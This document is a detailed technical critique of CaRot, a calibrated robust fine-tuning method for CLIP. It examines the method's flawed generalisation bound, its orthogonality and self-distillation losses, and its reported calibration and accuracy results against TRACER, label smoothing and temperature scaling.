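The inequalities are correct, but they replace a difference that can't exceed 1 with a bound that can't fall below 1.

$d/\sigma_{\min}$ is always at least $d$. Standardising gives every feature a variance of 1, so the diagonal of $\tilde\Sigma_{\text{ID}}$ consists of ones and the eigenvalues add up to $d$. Their average is therefore 1, and the smallest is at most 1. CLIP ViT-B/16 produces image vectors with 512 entries, so the right side of the theorem is at least 512. The left side is a mean squared difference between probabilities and never exceeds 1, so a fine-tuned model could be completely certain and always wrong on sketches without violating the bound.

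In a synthetic test, Oh and colleagues report values of $\sigma_{\min}$ between 2.09 and 6.60, but the same arithmetic shows that no covariance matrix of standardised features can have such values. They probably normalised the matrix differently, for instance without dividing by the number of samples.

If the sum is taken literally, someone who wanted the smallest possible bound would also ignore ID calibration, which is an odd result. With 512 features and a $\sigma_{\min}$ of 0.01, the singular-value term is 51,200. Raising $\sigma_{\min}$ by one part in 50,000 would lower the right side by about as much as reducing the ID calibration error from 1 to 0.

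### Gaps in the proof

The first step depends on the triangle inequality, which squared error does not satisfy. For the constants 0, 1/2 and 1, the squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, but the squared distances from 0 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1 add up to only 1/2. Absolute error, which Zhao and colleagues used, does satisfy the inequality, so the change to squared error introduced the problem.

The same three constant predictors give a counterexample to the intermediate result $\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + sd_{\mathcal{H}} + \Delta$. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains only these predictors, all ID labels are 0, and all OOD labels are 1. The calibrated reference is then 0 on ID data and 1 on OOD data.

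1. The model that always predicts 0 has an ID error of 0 and an OOD error of 1.
2. Two constants differ by the same amount everywhere, so $sd_{\mathcal{H}}$ is 0.
3. The best joint predictor is 1/2, with $\Delta = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$.

The inequality would then require that 1 is at most 1/2.

The usual fix is the inequality $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$. Applying it at both steps gives the correct but looser bound $\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h) \le 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + 2\,sd_{\mathcal{H}} + 4\Delta$. No fix is needed if one function $h_0$ in $\mathcal{H}$ serves as the reference on both domains, because then $\Delta$ is zero and the intermediate result follows directly from the definition of $sd_{\mathcal{H}}$. The final theorem holds either way because its right side is always at least $d$.

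The definition of the reference predictor is another weak point, because more than one function satisfies it. If 30% of the labels are positive, a model that returns 0.3 for every image is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that returns the true probability for each image. With balanced classes and the constant 0.5 as $h_0$, a classifier that gives every image its correct label with full certainty would have an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 but a calibration error of zero. The theorem's $\varepsilon$ is therefore not the same as calibration error, despite its name in the paper.

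Oh and colleagues list five conditions under which the bound becomes tight, meaning that its two sides are equal. One of them fits the two-feature example, since it asks for a linear model whose weights point along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, which here is the direction $x_1-x_2$. The fifth condition is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h,h^*) = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h,h^*)^2}{\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h,h^*)-1}.$$

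Solving $a-b = a/b$ for $a$ gives $a = b^2/(b-1)$. For any ID disagreement $b$ strictly between 0 and 1, the numerator is positive and the denominator negative, so the OOD disagreement $a$ would have to be negative, which is impossible for a mean square. The step from difference to ratio is therefore never an equality, and the bound is never tight.

### What the multiplicative form can say

The theorem by Dong and Ma does not have these problems, because it multiplies the ID error by $d/\sigma_{\min}$. The result is small whenever the ID error is small enough. They also allow for a true labelling function $y(x)$ that no member of $\mathcal{F}$ matches exactly. If the best member misses it by at most $\epsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$, averaged over the two distributions, every model $f$ in the class satisfies

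$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(y-f)^2] \le (8\tau+4)\,\epsilon_{\mathcal{F}} + 4\tau\,\mathbb{E}_P[(y-f)^2].$$

The factors 4 and 8 come from the repaired triangle inequality. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true function, the definition of $\tau$ gives the simpler bound $\tau\,\mathbb{E}_P[(y-f)^2]$.

For calibration, the natural reference is the true probability $\eta(x) = \mathbb{P}(y=1\mid x)$, which stays the same under covariate shift. The squared distance between a model and $\eta$ is never smaller than the model's calibration error. Calibration error first averages $\eta$ over all inputs with the same prediction, and averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If $\eta$ is additive and the other assumptions hold, it follows that

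$$\text{OOD calibration error} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[(h-\eta)^2] \;\le\; \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[(h-\eta)^2].$$

We can test this chain with an invented example in which two features each take the values 1 and −1 equally often. The true probability of a positive label is $\eta = \frac12 + \frac14(x_1+x_2)$, which is 1 if both features are 1, 0 if both are −1, and one half if they differ. On ID data the features have a correlation of 0.8, so they agree 90% of the time. They aren't Gaussian, but the limit $d/\sigma_{\min} = 2/0.2 = 10$ still holds because any function of a two-valued feature is linear.

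A model that uses only $x_1$, returning 0.95 when it is 1 and 0.05 when it is −1, is perfectly calibrated on ID data because 95% of the inputs with $x_1 = 1$ have a positive label. If the correlation between the features becomes −1, they always differ, and each label is equally likely to be positive or negative. The model is still 95% confident but is correct only half the time, so its ECE is 0.45.

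| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| ID calibration error | 0 |
| ID squared distance to the true probability | 0.0225 |
| Limit from the multiplicative form, 10 × 0.0225 | 0.225 |
| OOD calibration error (squared) | 0.2025 |
| Right side of the additive theorem, without the sampling term | at least 10 |

The multiplicative limit of 0.225 is close to the actual error of 0.2025. The example also shows that perfect ID calibration alone does not prevent calibration error on shifted data. The multiplicative form depends on the ID distance to the true probability, which equals the ID Brier score minus the part that no model can remove. This distance reflects failure to use an informative feature as well as miscalibration, so it can be large even for a model that is well calibrated on ImageNet.

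For CLIP, even the multiplicative form of the bound would rarely rule out much. With 512 features and $\sigma_{\min}$ at its maximum of 1, the limit falls below 1 only if the ID squared distance is less than about 0.002. If redundant features reduce $\sigma_{\min}$ to 0.01, the distance has to be a hundred times smaller. The form does explain why lower redundancy and lower ID error could each help, and halving the ID distance lowers the limit as much as doubling $\sigma_{\min}$.

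### The replies of Oh and colleagues

Oh and colleagues concede that their bound "seems quite loose" for models with many features and argue that their experiments nevertheless support the method. But the bound is worse than loose. It permits every possible result, including extreme ones that a loose bound can still exclude, so no experiment could contradict it. Experiments can show whether ID calibration and $\sigma_{\min}$ predict OOD errors, but the theorem gives no reason to expect any particular relationship.

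They also defend the assumptions, and consider additivity realistic because modern classifiers usually put a simple linear layer on top of a large feature extractor. The logits are additive, since they are weighted sums of features, but calibration is a property of the probabilities, which come from a sigmoid or softmax of the logits and are not additive. A non-constant linear function of Gaussian features can't serve as a probability either, since it takes values below 0 and above 1. One could apply Dong and Ma's theorem to the logits instead. A sigmoid shrinks any difference between two logits by at least a factor of four, so logits that stay close under shift give probabilities that stay close. But the ID error would then have to be small in the logits, which is a stricter requirement when predictions are near 0 or 1.

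The paper supports the Gaussian assumption by citing proofs that the outputs of infinitely wide networks are Gaussian processes, and it predicts that the assumption will become more realistic as models grow wider. Those proofs fix the inputs and draw the network's weights at random, whereas the theorem needs features that are Gaussian across images in one trained network. The assumption isn't needed for linear functions, because the smallest eigenvalue limits cancellation directly. If additivity holds because the classifier is linear, each feature only needs to keep its mean and variance under shift.

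The theorem requires ID and OOD features to have identical marginal distributions. Oh and colleagues write that the features overlap, which is a much weaker condition. Dong and Ma prove a result for two discrete features that shows the effect of a mismatch. Their bound contains an extra factor, the largest ratio between the test and training probabilities of any single feature value. A feature value that is 50 times as common in sketches as in photographs would make that bound 50 times as large. Oh and colleagues also shift the means of some features in their synthetic test, so the marginals do not match there.

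A final defence of the bound is that it guides method design. Reviewers of an earlier version, whose bound used a discrepancy term instead of a singular value, called the theorem commonplace in domain adaptation and asked which part of CaRot reduces the discrepancy. *General Response* replies that the bound holds for any classifier and that CaRot reflects each component of the bound. The authors "speculate" that contrastive learning preserves more diverse features and so keeps the singular values larger. The published version adds a training loss meant to raise $\sigma_{\min}$.

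As guidance, the singular-value term has a limitation that two features again make visible. One can replace $x_1$ and $x_2$ with

$$u = \frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}, \qquad v = \frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

On ID data, $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so $\sigma_{\min}$ rises from $1-\rho$ to 1. A linear classifier can compute the same functions from $u$ and $v$ as from the original features, so the shift can affect it just as much. If the shift changes the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ to −1, the variance of $v$ rises from 1 to $2/(1-\rho)$. The marginal distribution of $v$ then differs between ID and shifted data, and the theorem no longer applies. A larger $\sigma_{\min}$ therefore reduces the risk only if the new features also keep their individual distributions on shifted images, and ImageNet photographs alone can't show whether they do.

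## CaRot, a fine-tuning method built to preserve calibration

CaRot (calibrated robust fine-tuning) adds two terms to FLYP. The first is a penalty on the last layer of the image encoder, which is meant to raise $\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest singular value in the bound. The second trains the model to match the probabilities predicted by a copy of itself whose weights are a moving average of its past weights, which is meant to improve calibration on ImageNet. Oh and colleagues report an OOD ECE of 0.0791 for a ViT-B/16 trained with CaRot, compared with 0.1836 for FLYP alone and 0.0736 for zero-shot CLIP. CaRot is also more accurate than both.

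### The training procedure

Training uses two copies of CLIP that start from the same pre-trained weights. Gradient descent updates one copy, called the student. The weights of the other copy, called the teacher, move slowly toward the student's.

1. Draw a batch of 512 labelled images and write a caption for each label from a randomly chosen template.
2. Encode the images and captions with the student and compute the similarity of every image to every caption.
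3. Compute the contrastive loss from these similarities.
4. Compute the orthogonality penalty from the matrix $W_v$, the linear projection at the end of the image encoder.
5. Encode the same batch with the teacher and compute its similarities.
6. Measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, once for images choosing among captions and once for captions choosing among images.
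7. Add up the three losses and update both of the student's encoders.
8. After every 500 steps, replace the teacher's weights $\psi$ with $\alpha\psi + (1-\alpha)\theta$, where $\theta$ are the student's weights.

Write $q_i^I$ for the student's probabilities over all captions in the batch, given image $i$, and $q_i^T$ for its probabilities over all images, given caption $i$. A tilde marks the teacher's versions. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the losses are

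$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCL}} &= -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\log q_i^I(i) + \log q_i^T(i)\bigr] + R(\theta),\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{OC}} &= \lVert W_v^\top W_v - \mathbf{I}\rVert_F^2,\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\text{KL}(\tilde q_i^I\,\Vert\,q_i^I) + \text{KL}(\tilde q_i^T\,\Vert\,q_i^T)\bigr],
\end{aligned}$$

and the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MCL}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OC}} + 1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}.$$

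$R$ stands for any regularisation term. The orthogonality penalty sums the squared entries of $W_v^\top W_v - \mathbf{I}$, so it is zero when the columns of $W_v$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\text{KL}(a\Vert b)=\sum_j a_j\log(a_j/b_j)$ is zero when the distributions $a$ and $b$ are identical.

The momentum $\alpha$ rises linearly over the first fifth of training and ends at 0.9. The other training settings follow FLYP, including the learning rate of 1e-5 and the ten epochs, or 25,000 steps. The trained model classifies images the same way FLYP does, so CaRot adds overhead only during training.

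### What the orthogonality penalty can and cannot do

In ViT-B/16, $W_v$ maps 768 inner features to the 512 entries of the image vector. If two of its columns are nearly parallel, two entries of every image vector are nearly redundant, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero. The penalty pushes such columns apart.

Oh and colleagues support this by claiming that the covariance matrix of the image vectors has at least as high a rank (number of linearly independent directions) with an orthonormal projection as with any other. But if the inner features have full rank and the 512 columns of $W_v$ are already independent, as they are in almost any trained matrix, both ranks are 512 and comparing them doesn't support the claim about calibration. A covariance matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 1 has the same rank as one with eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01, but its smallest eigenvalue is 100 times larger.

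The case for the penalty therefore rests on effective rank, which measures how evenly the variance spreads over the available directions. A short calculation makes this precise. Let $\kappa(M)$ be the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, and $\Sigma_Z$ the covariance matrix of the inner features. Ignoring the final rescaling of image vectors to length one,

$$\sigma_{\min}(\tilde\Sigma_{\text{ID}}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa(W_v)^2\,\kappa(\Sigma_Z)}.$$

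An orthonormal projection has $\kappa(W_v)=1$, the best possible value. The penalty can therefore stop the last layer from adding redundancy, but it can't remove redundancy already in the inner features.

Oh and colleagues also tried to increase $\sigma_{\min}$ directly by subtracting it from the loss. This gave almost the same results, with an OOD accuracy of 62.40% and an ECE of 0.0770, compared with 62.55% and 0.0791 for the orthogonality penalty. They kept the orthogonality penalty because it needs much less computation.

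### The contrastive loss as a singular value decomposition

A simplified model shows what the contrastive loss and the penalty do together. Following an analysis by Nakada and colleagues (2023), Oh and colleagues treat the inner features $\hat I_i$ of the images and $\hat T_i$ of the captions as fixed, so that only the two projection matrices $W_v$ and $W_l$ change. A gradient step on the penalised loss then works towards

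$$\max_{W_v,\,W_l}\; \text{tr}(W_v^\top S\,W_l) - \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert W_vW_l^\top\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W_v^\top W_v = \mathbf{I}.$$

The matrix $S$ is a weighted sum of the products $\hat I_i\hat T_i^\top$ for matching pairs, minus a weighted sum of $\hat I_i\hat T_j^\top$ for mismatched ones. It records which image features occur together with which caption features. The constant $\rho$ sets the strength of the regularisation term.

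Completing the square shows that, apart from a constant, the objective equals $-\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert S/\rho - W_vW_l^\top\rVert_F^2$. It is therefore largest when the product of the two projections is the best approximation of $S/\rho$ that their limited rank allows. The singular value decomposition gives that approximation by keeping only the largest singular values of $S$. The contrastive loss therefore keeps the directions in which images and captions vary together most strongly.

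In this linear model, the orthogonality constraint doesn't change the best product $W_vW_l^\top$, although Oh and colleagues describe it as narrowing the space of solutions. Any such product can be rewritten so that $W_v$ has orthonormal columns, by moving the remaining factor into $W_l$. This changes the spread of the image vectors but keeps every image-text similarity the same. Similarly, recombining the features $u$ and $v$ raised $\sigma_{\min}$ without changing what a linear classifier could compute. Real CLIP rescales its vectors to length one, so the constraint can affect its similarities.

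Constraining both projections, however, would leave their product with only singular values of 0 and 1, so the model could no longer give strong directions more weight than weak ones. This may be why also penalizing the text projection made the results slightly worse, lowering OOD accuracy by 0.15 points and raising OOD ECE by 0.02.

### How the teacher limits confidence

For one image, the derivative of the KL term with respect to the student's logits is $q - \tilde q$, the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities. Combining it with the contrastive loss, using the weights as printed, gives the probabilities at which the gradient for that image is zero:

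$$q = 0.25\,\mathbb{1} + 0.75\,\tilde q,$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for the correct caption and 0 for the others. If the teacher gives the correct caption 60%, the student's target is 70%. The knowledge distillation that Nam and colleagues tested had a much weaker weight, and its target in the same situation was 96.4%.

If the teacher never changed, the student's target would stay at 70%. CaRot moves the teacher toward the student during training, so the target rises. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that averaging weights averages probabilities and that the student always reaches its target. Each update then multiplies the teacher's distance from 100% by 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975. After the 50 updates in a full run, the teacher's probability has risen from 60% to 89%, and the student's target is about 92%. If the teacher were updated at every step, both would be nearly 100% before the end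 of the first epoch. In this approximation, self-distillation only delays overconfidence, and the final model's calibration depends on how slowly the teacher changes.

The original model's share of the teacher also shrinks during training. With a constant momentum of 0.9, the zero-shot weights make up 35% of the teacher after two epochs, 7% at the halfway point and 0.5% at the end. By then the teacher is mostly an average of the student's weights from the last few epochs.

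### Self-distillation and label smoothing

Label smoothing is a simpler way to keep the target below 100%. It mixes the correct label with a uniform distribution, so with a strength of 0.1, the correct caption gets a target of about 90% on every image. Self-distillation varies the target from image to image. Oh and colleagues give the example of a dog photograph, which is easy to tell from airplanes and cars but harder to tell from cats and wolves. If the teacher gives the correct caption 99% in a batch with airplanes and cars and 60% in a batch with cats and wolves, the student's targets are 99% and 70%.

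The teacher can also correct a flaw in the contrastive labels. In a random batch of 512 images from 1,000 classes, about 40% of the images have the same class as another image in the batch. The contrastive loss treats the other image's caption as wrong even though it names the right class, while a good teacher gives both captions similar probabilities.

Oh and colleagues compared the two methods, adding each to the contrastive loss with the orthogonality penalty.

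| Added to the loss | Accuracy, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.51% | 0.0651 | 59.51% | 0.1803 |
| Label smoothing | 82.53% | 0.0475 | 59.60% | 0.1262 |
| Self-distillation | 83.13% | 0.0470 | 62.55% | 0.0791 |

Self-distillation and label smoothing are equally well calibrated on ImageNet. Under shift, self-distillation has a much lower ECE, mainly because of ImageNet-Sketch (0.0699 against 0.1533) and ObjectNet (0.1075 against 0.1993). Label smoothing is slightly better on ImageNet-R.

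Part of self-distillation's advantage over label smoothing under shift comes from its higher accuracy. If the models are overconfident in every bin, their mean confidences are 77.5% with neither method, 72.2% with label smoothing and 70.5% with self-distillation. Label smoothing therefore lowered confidence by about five points without changing accuracy, while self-distillation lowered it by seven points and raised accuracy by three. That accuracy gain accounts for well over half of self-distillation's lead. The comparison includes only one label-smoothing run, whereas Oh and colleagues chose the weight for self-distillation from several values, so stronger smoothing might have closed some of the gap.

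### The objection that the method is not new

Reviewers of an earlier version pointed out that contrastive learning and self-distillation were well known, and that *Data-Efficient Language-Supervised Zero-Shot Learning with Self-Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2021) had already combined them. One reviewer called the components "not novel at all", though another still considered the new application valuable.

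*General Response* answers that Cheng and colleagues wanted to pre-train image-text models with less data, while CaRot addresses calibration during fine-tuning and follows from a theorem. The theorem is weak support because its bound rules out no outcome. The reply also names a technical difference that is more important than it looks. Cheng and colleagues minimise $\text{KL}(q\Vert\tilde q)$, with the student first, whereas CaRot minimises $\text{KL}(\tilde q\Vert q)$, with the teacher first.

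Oh and colleagues explain that the student-first version also maximises the entropy of the student's predictions. This isn't an advantage for calibration, even though higher entropy means less confidence, and an example with two captions suggests why. In the example, the teacher gives the captions probabilities of 70% and 30%, while the student gives them 99.9% and 0.1%.

| Order | Divergence | Gradient on the first logit |
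|---|---|---|
| Student first | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| Teacher first (CaRot) | 1.46 | 0.299 |

As the student approaches certainty, the student-first divergence levels off at 0.36 and its gradient vanishes, so it can hardly correct a model that is already very overconfident. The teacher-first divergence grows without limit, and its gradient stays close to 0.3.

In the replies to reviewers, the method of Cheng and colleagues reached an OOD accuracy of 60.99% and an OOD ECE of 0.1558. The version of CaRot at the time reached 62.22% and 0.0916, and FLYP reached 59.46% and 0.1831. Reversing the divergence could plausibly account for the gap between CaRot and the method of Cheng and colleagues, though one method's settings may also have suited the task better.

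### Results on ViT-B/16

| Test set | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, CaRot | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, Lipsum-FT | ECE, CaRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.33% | 83.13% | 0.0570 | 0.0384 | 0.0470 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.93% | 74.11% | 0.0548 | 0.0516 | 0.0367 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.71% | 77.71% | 0.0541 | 0.0426 | 0.0575 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.95% | 51.60% | 0.0967 | 0.1290 | 0.1240 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.26% | 52.71% | 0.0850 | 0.1023 | 0.0699 |
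| ObjectNet | 54.17% | 56.60% | 0.0780 | 0.1315 | 0.1075 |
| Average of the five shifts | 58.39% | 62.55% | 0.0736 | 0.0914 | 0.0791 |

Unlike the other fine-tuned models, CaRot matches or beats zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on every test set. On ImageNet, CaRot is practically as accurate as Lipsum-FT (83.30%).

Zero-shot CLIP has a slightly lower average calibration error (ECE) under shift than CaRot. CaRot is better calibrated on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, negligibly worse on ImageNet-R, and worse on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. For a user who needs ImageNet accuracy, a gain of almost 15 points outweighs a rise of 0.0055 in average ECE, but the rise is nearly 0.03 on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

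On ImageNet-Sketch, CaRot's mean confidence was at most 59.7%, while FT's was about 75%. CaRot gained 4.5 points of accuracy over zero-shot CLIP on these images, and its calibration error still fell.

Among the fine-tuned models, CaRot has the lowest average ECE under shift, 0.0123 below Lipsum-FT. This lead is less certain than its lead over FLYP, because the Lipsum-FT row may combine accuracies and calibration errors from two different models. Lipsum-FT is better calibrated than CaRot on ImageNet and ImageNet-R.

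Oh and colleagues also tested the models on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C. CaRot generally had higher accuracy and lower ECE than the other methods. Its lead was largest for changes that affect the whole image, such as snow, fog, brightness and contrast, and small for fine distortions such as JPEG compression and elastic transforms, which warp the image locally.

### ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50

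The larger ViT-L/14 shows the same pattern. CaRot reaches 86.95% accuracy on ImageNet and 74.13% under shift, the latter 3.2 points above zero-shot CLIP. Its OOD ECE is 0.0737, compared with 0.0711 for zero-shot CLIP. It is again better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch and worse calibrated on the other three datasets.

In *General Response*, the earlier version of CaRot, which had no orthogonality penalty, scored 0.0686 on this backbone, slightly better than zero-shot CLIP. On ViT-B/16, the published version instead did better than the earlier one, scoring 0.0791 compared with 0.0917. Other settings may have changed between the two versions, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

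CaRot does not preserve calibration on ResNet-50. Its average OOD ECE is 0.1714, which is lower than FLYP's 0.2127 but 1.8 times zero-shot CLIP's 0.0955. Its average accuracy of 42.71% equals FLYP's and barely exceeds zero-shot CLIP's 42.52%, because a large gain on ImageNet-V2 offsets a loss of more than eight points on ImageNet-R.

The ResNet-50 results also contain an apparent misprint. The five calibration errors listed for CaRot average 0.2109 instead of the stated 0.1714, and the values for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch are identical at 0.3435. The Sketch value is probably the wrong one, because ImageNet-A has by far the highest error for every other method. A Sketch ECE of about 0.146 would give the stated mean, which is also close to the earlier version's mean of 0.1792, suggesting that it is roughly correct.

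### CaRot with WiSE-FT

Averaging CaRot's weights with those of zero-shot CLIP raises OOD accuracy from 62.55% to 63.81% but lowers ImageNet accuracy from 83.13% to 82.36%. The average OOD ECE stays at 0.0791 because small decreases on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cancel small increases on the other three sets.

Averaging also removes most of CaRot's lead in accuracy. Under shift, CaRot is 3.15 points more accurate than FLYP before averaging and 0.39 points more accurate afterwards, and FLYP is ahead on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. A user who cares only about accuracy can get nearly the same result from FLYP and WiSE-FT, without a teacher. The calibration gap remains large after averaging, with an error of 0.0791 for CaRot and 0.1530 for FLYP, so calibration is a better reason than accuracy to use CaRot.

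### TRACER and the moving teacher

In *TRACER*, the most direct successor to CaRot, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the contrastive loss but change the teacher. They argue that an exponential moving average follows the student too closely. In their experiments, the KL divergence between teacher and student shrank steadily during training. It fell to almost zero very quickly when they updated the teacher at every step, as the rough calculation above predicts.

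TRACER's teacher is a weighted average of the student's parameters throughout training. The average favors the beginning and end of training, so the pre-trained model still contributes noticeably. TRACER also replaces CaRot's self-distillation loss with four distillation terms, which compare features as well as similarities, and drops the orthogonality penalty.

The accompanying theory assumes that the encoders are linear and the text encoder is frozen. With the new teacher, the student converges to the best solution for the new task in the directions that the training images cover, and keeps its pre-trained weights in all others. Under the same assumptions, fine-tuning without any teacher converges to the same solution, so the theory can't explain why the final model should be more robust, and any benefit has to come from stopping before convergence.

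| ViT-B/16 | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.33% | 58.39% | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| CaRot | 83.15% | 62.54% | 0.047 | 0.079 |
| TRACER | 82.76% | 64.07% | 0.045 | 0.073 |

TRACER lowers average ECE under shift to the zero-shot level. With five times as much weight on distillation, ECE falls further to 0.067, but ImageNet accuracy drops to 81.1%. A TRACER experiment supports the idea that the teacher should keep some weight on the original model. When Asadollahzadeh and colleagues shifted the teacher's weighting towards the middle of training and left the rest of the method unchanged, accuracy under shift fell from 64.07% to 62.79%, close to CaRot's level.

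They also timed the methods on ViT-B/16. An epoch took about 16 minutes for standard fine-tuning, 29 for CaRot and 22 for TRACER. They attribute CaRot's extra time to spectral regularisation, whose compute time grows with the cube of the number of features. That fits the variant that computes $\sigma_{\min}$ directly. The published penalty requires only the product $W_v^\top W_v$, which takes about 200 million multiplications per step. ViT-B/16 uses more than that to process a single image, so something else must explain most of CaRot's extra time.

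### How far the results have been confirmed

The evidence for CaRot's calibration still comes from Oh and colleagues, because TRACER's comparison does not appear to be an independent replication. TRACER reports its ViT-B/16 accuracies as averages over three random seeds, but the 24 accuracies it lists for LP-FT, FLYP, Lipsum-FT and CaRot all differ from those of Oh and colleagues by 0.02 or 0.03 points. Fresh training runs should have produced larger and less regular differences, since the reported standard deviations between seeds range from 0.05 to 0.35. CaRot's calibration errors on ViT-B/16 equal the original ones after rounding, and the rows for the other two backbones repeat the published values exactly, except for one mean.

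The exception is CaRot's ResNet-50 average, which Asadollahzadeh and colleagues recomputed as 0.2109 from the misprinted list. TRACER's 0.1807 is a clear improvement on that figure, but it is slightly worse than the 0.1714 that Oh and colleagues state for CaRot.

### Calibrated prompt tuning

CaRot's losses can also help with prompt tuning, which other recent work on calibrating adapted CLIP models uses instead of full fine-tuning. *General Response* applies them, using 16 images per class, to MaPLe, a method that learns input vectors for both encoders and trains 2.85% of the weights. Averaged over ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch, ECE was 0.0712 for zero-shot CLIP, 0.0972 for MaPLe with cross-entropy and 0.0870 with CaRot's losses. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 58.7%. CaRot removed about 40% of the calibration error that prompt tuning added, a smaller share than in full fine-tuning.

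*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a calibration method for MaPLe on the same four shifted sets. *M-PFT* (2026), which also calibrates prompt tuning, reports an average ECE of 0.020 on these sets for the classes used in training, compared with 0.039 for zero-shot CLIP in the same test. That zero-shot ECE is only about half what Oh and colleagues measured, so *M-PFT*'s results are not directly comparable with theirs.

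## Temperature scaling and other corrections compared with calibrated training

CaRot takes nearly twice as long to train as standard fine-tuning, while temperature scaling divides a finished model's logits by one fitted number and takes almost no compute. One reviewer quoted in *General Response* therefore thought temperature scaling "still works as a more practical method" and doubted that people would choose CaRot for the remaining improvement. Another reviewer called CaRot's gains after temperature scaling "very minor".

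A temperature fitted on ImageNet closes about two thirds of the gap in OOD ECE between FT and CaRot, and one fitted on deliberately degraded images closes nearly all of it. But temperature scaling never changes a predicted class, so FT remains five percentage points less accurate than CaRot on the shifted sets.

### Why the best temperature changes with the images

The best temperature depends on how confident a model is and how often it is right, and both change under shift. If a hypothetical two-class model's logits differ by the same margin on every image in a test set, calibration requires a margin of ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 1.99 at 88% accuracy and ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85 at 70%.

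| Model | Test set | Margin | Accuracy | Confidence | Best temperature | Confidence at the photographs' temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Photographs | 4 | 88% | 98.2% | 2.01 | 88.0% |
| A | Sketches | 3 | 70% | 95.3% | 3.54 | 81.7% |
| B | Photographs | 1.5 | 88% | 81.8% | 0.75 | 88.0% |
| B | Sketches | 1 | 70% | 73.1% | 1.18 | 79.1% |

Model A is overconfident everywhere, and the temperature fitted on photographs cuts its calibration error on sketches from 25.3 points to 11.7. Model B is underconfident on photographs, so its fitted temperature is below 1, which raises its confidence on all images. It was already slightly overconfident on sketches, so its calibration error there grows from 3.1 points to 9.1.

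In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that temperature scaling can improve or worsen calibration under distribution shift in ImageNet classifiers, though they tested no CLIP models. They fitted the temperature on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images. An older ResNet and Vision Transformer were overconfident, and scaling improved their calibration on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. Three newer models were underconfident on ImageNet. For one of these, ConvNeXt, scaling lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.094 to 0.016 on ImageNet and also helped on ImageNet-V2, but it raised ECE on ImageNet-A. For another, EVA, scaling raised ECE even on ImageNet-V2, and by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest severities of ImageNet-C.

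Isotonic regression and splines are more flexible than temperature scaling because they fit a whole curve from confidence to accuracy. They gave better calibration on ImageNet, but their advantage shrank as the shift grew, and they sometimes did worse than temperature scaling.

Temperature scaling doesn't always help overconfident models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of satellite images, fitting the temperature on clean images. On images with a medium level of cloud, one model's ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

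### Scaling the fine-tuned CLIP models

Oh and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each fine-tuned ViT-B/16 by minimising its ECE on ImageNet. The table gives the calibration errors after scaling.

| Test set | FT | LP-FT | FLYP | Lipsum-FT | CaRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.0463 | 0.0382 | 0.0392 | 0.0380 | 0.0401 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.0786 | 0.0509 | 0.0633 | 0.0599 | 0.0527 |
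| ImageNet-R | 0.0484 | 0.0477 | 0.0532 | 0.0419 | 0.0437 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1798 | 0.1450 | 0.1792 | 0.1445 | 0.1520 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.1408 | 0.1028 | 0.1370 | 0.1165 | 0.0802 |
| ObjectNet | 0.1820 | 0.1433 | 0.1760 | 0.1362 | 0.1373 |
| Average of the five shifts | 0.1259 | 0.0979 | 0.1217 | 0.0998 | 0.0931 |
| Same average before scaling | 0.2186 | 0.1468 | 0.1836 | 0.0914 | 0.0791 |

The printed results for zero-shot CLIP are identical to FLYP's in every column, which must be a mistake. *General Response* gives zero-shot CLIP an ECE of 0.0561 on ImageNet and 0.0752 under shift after scaling, close to the unscaled values of 0.0570 and 0.0736.

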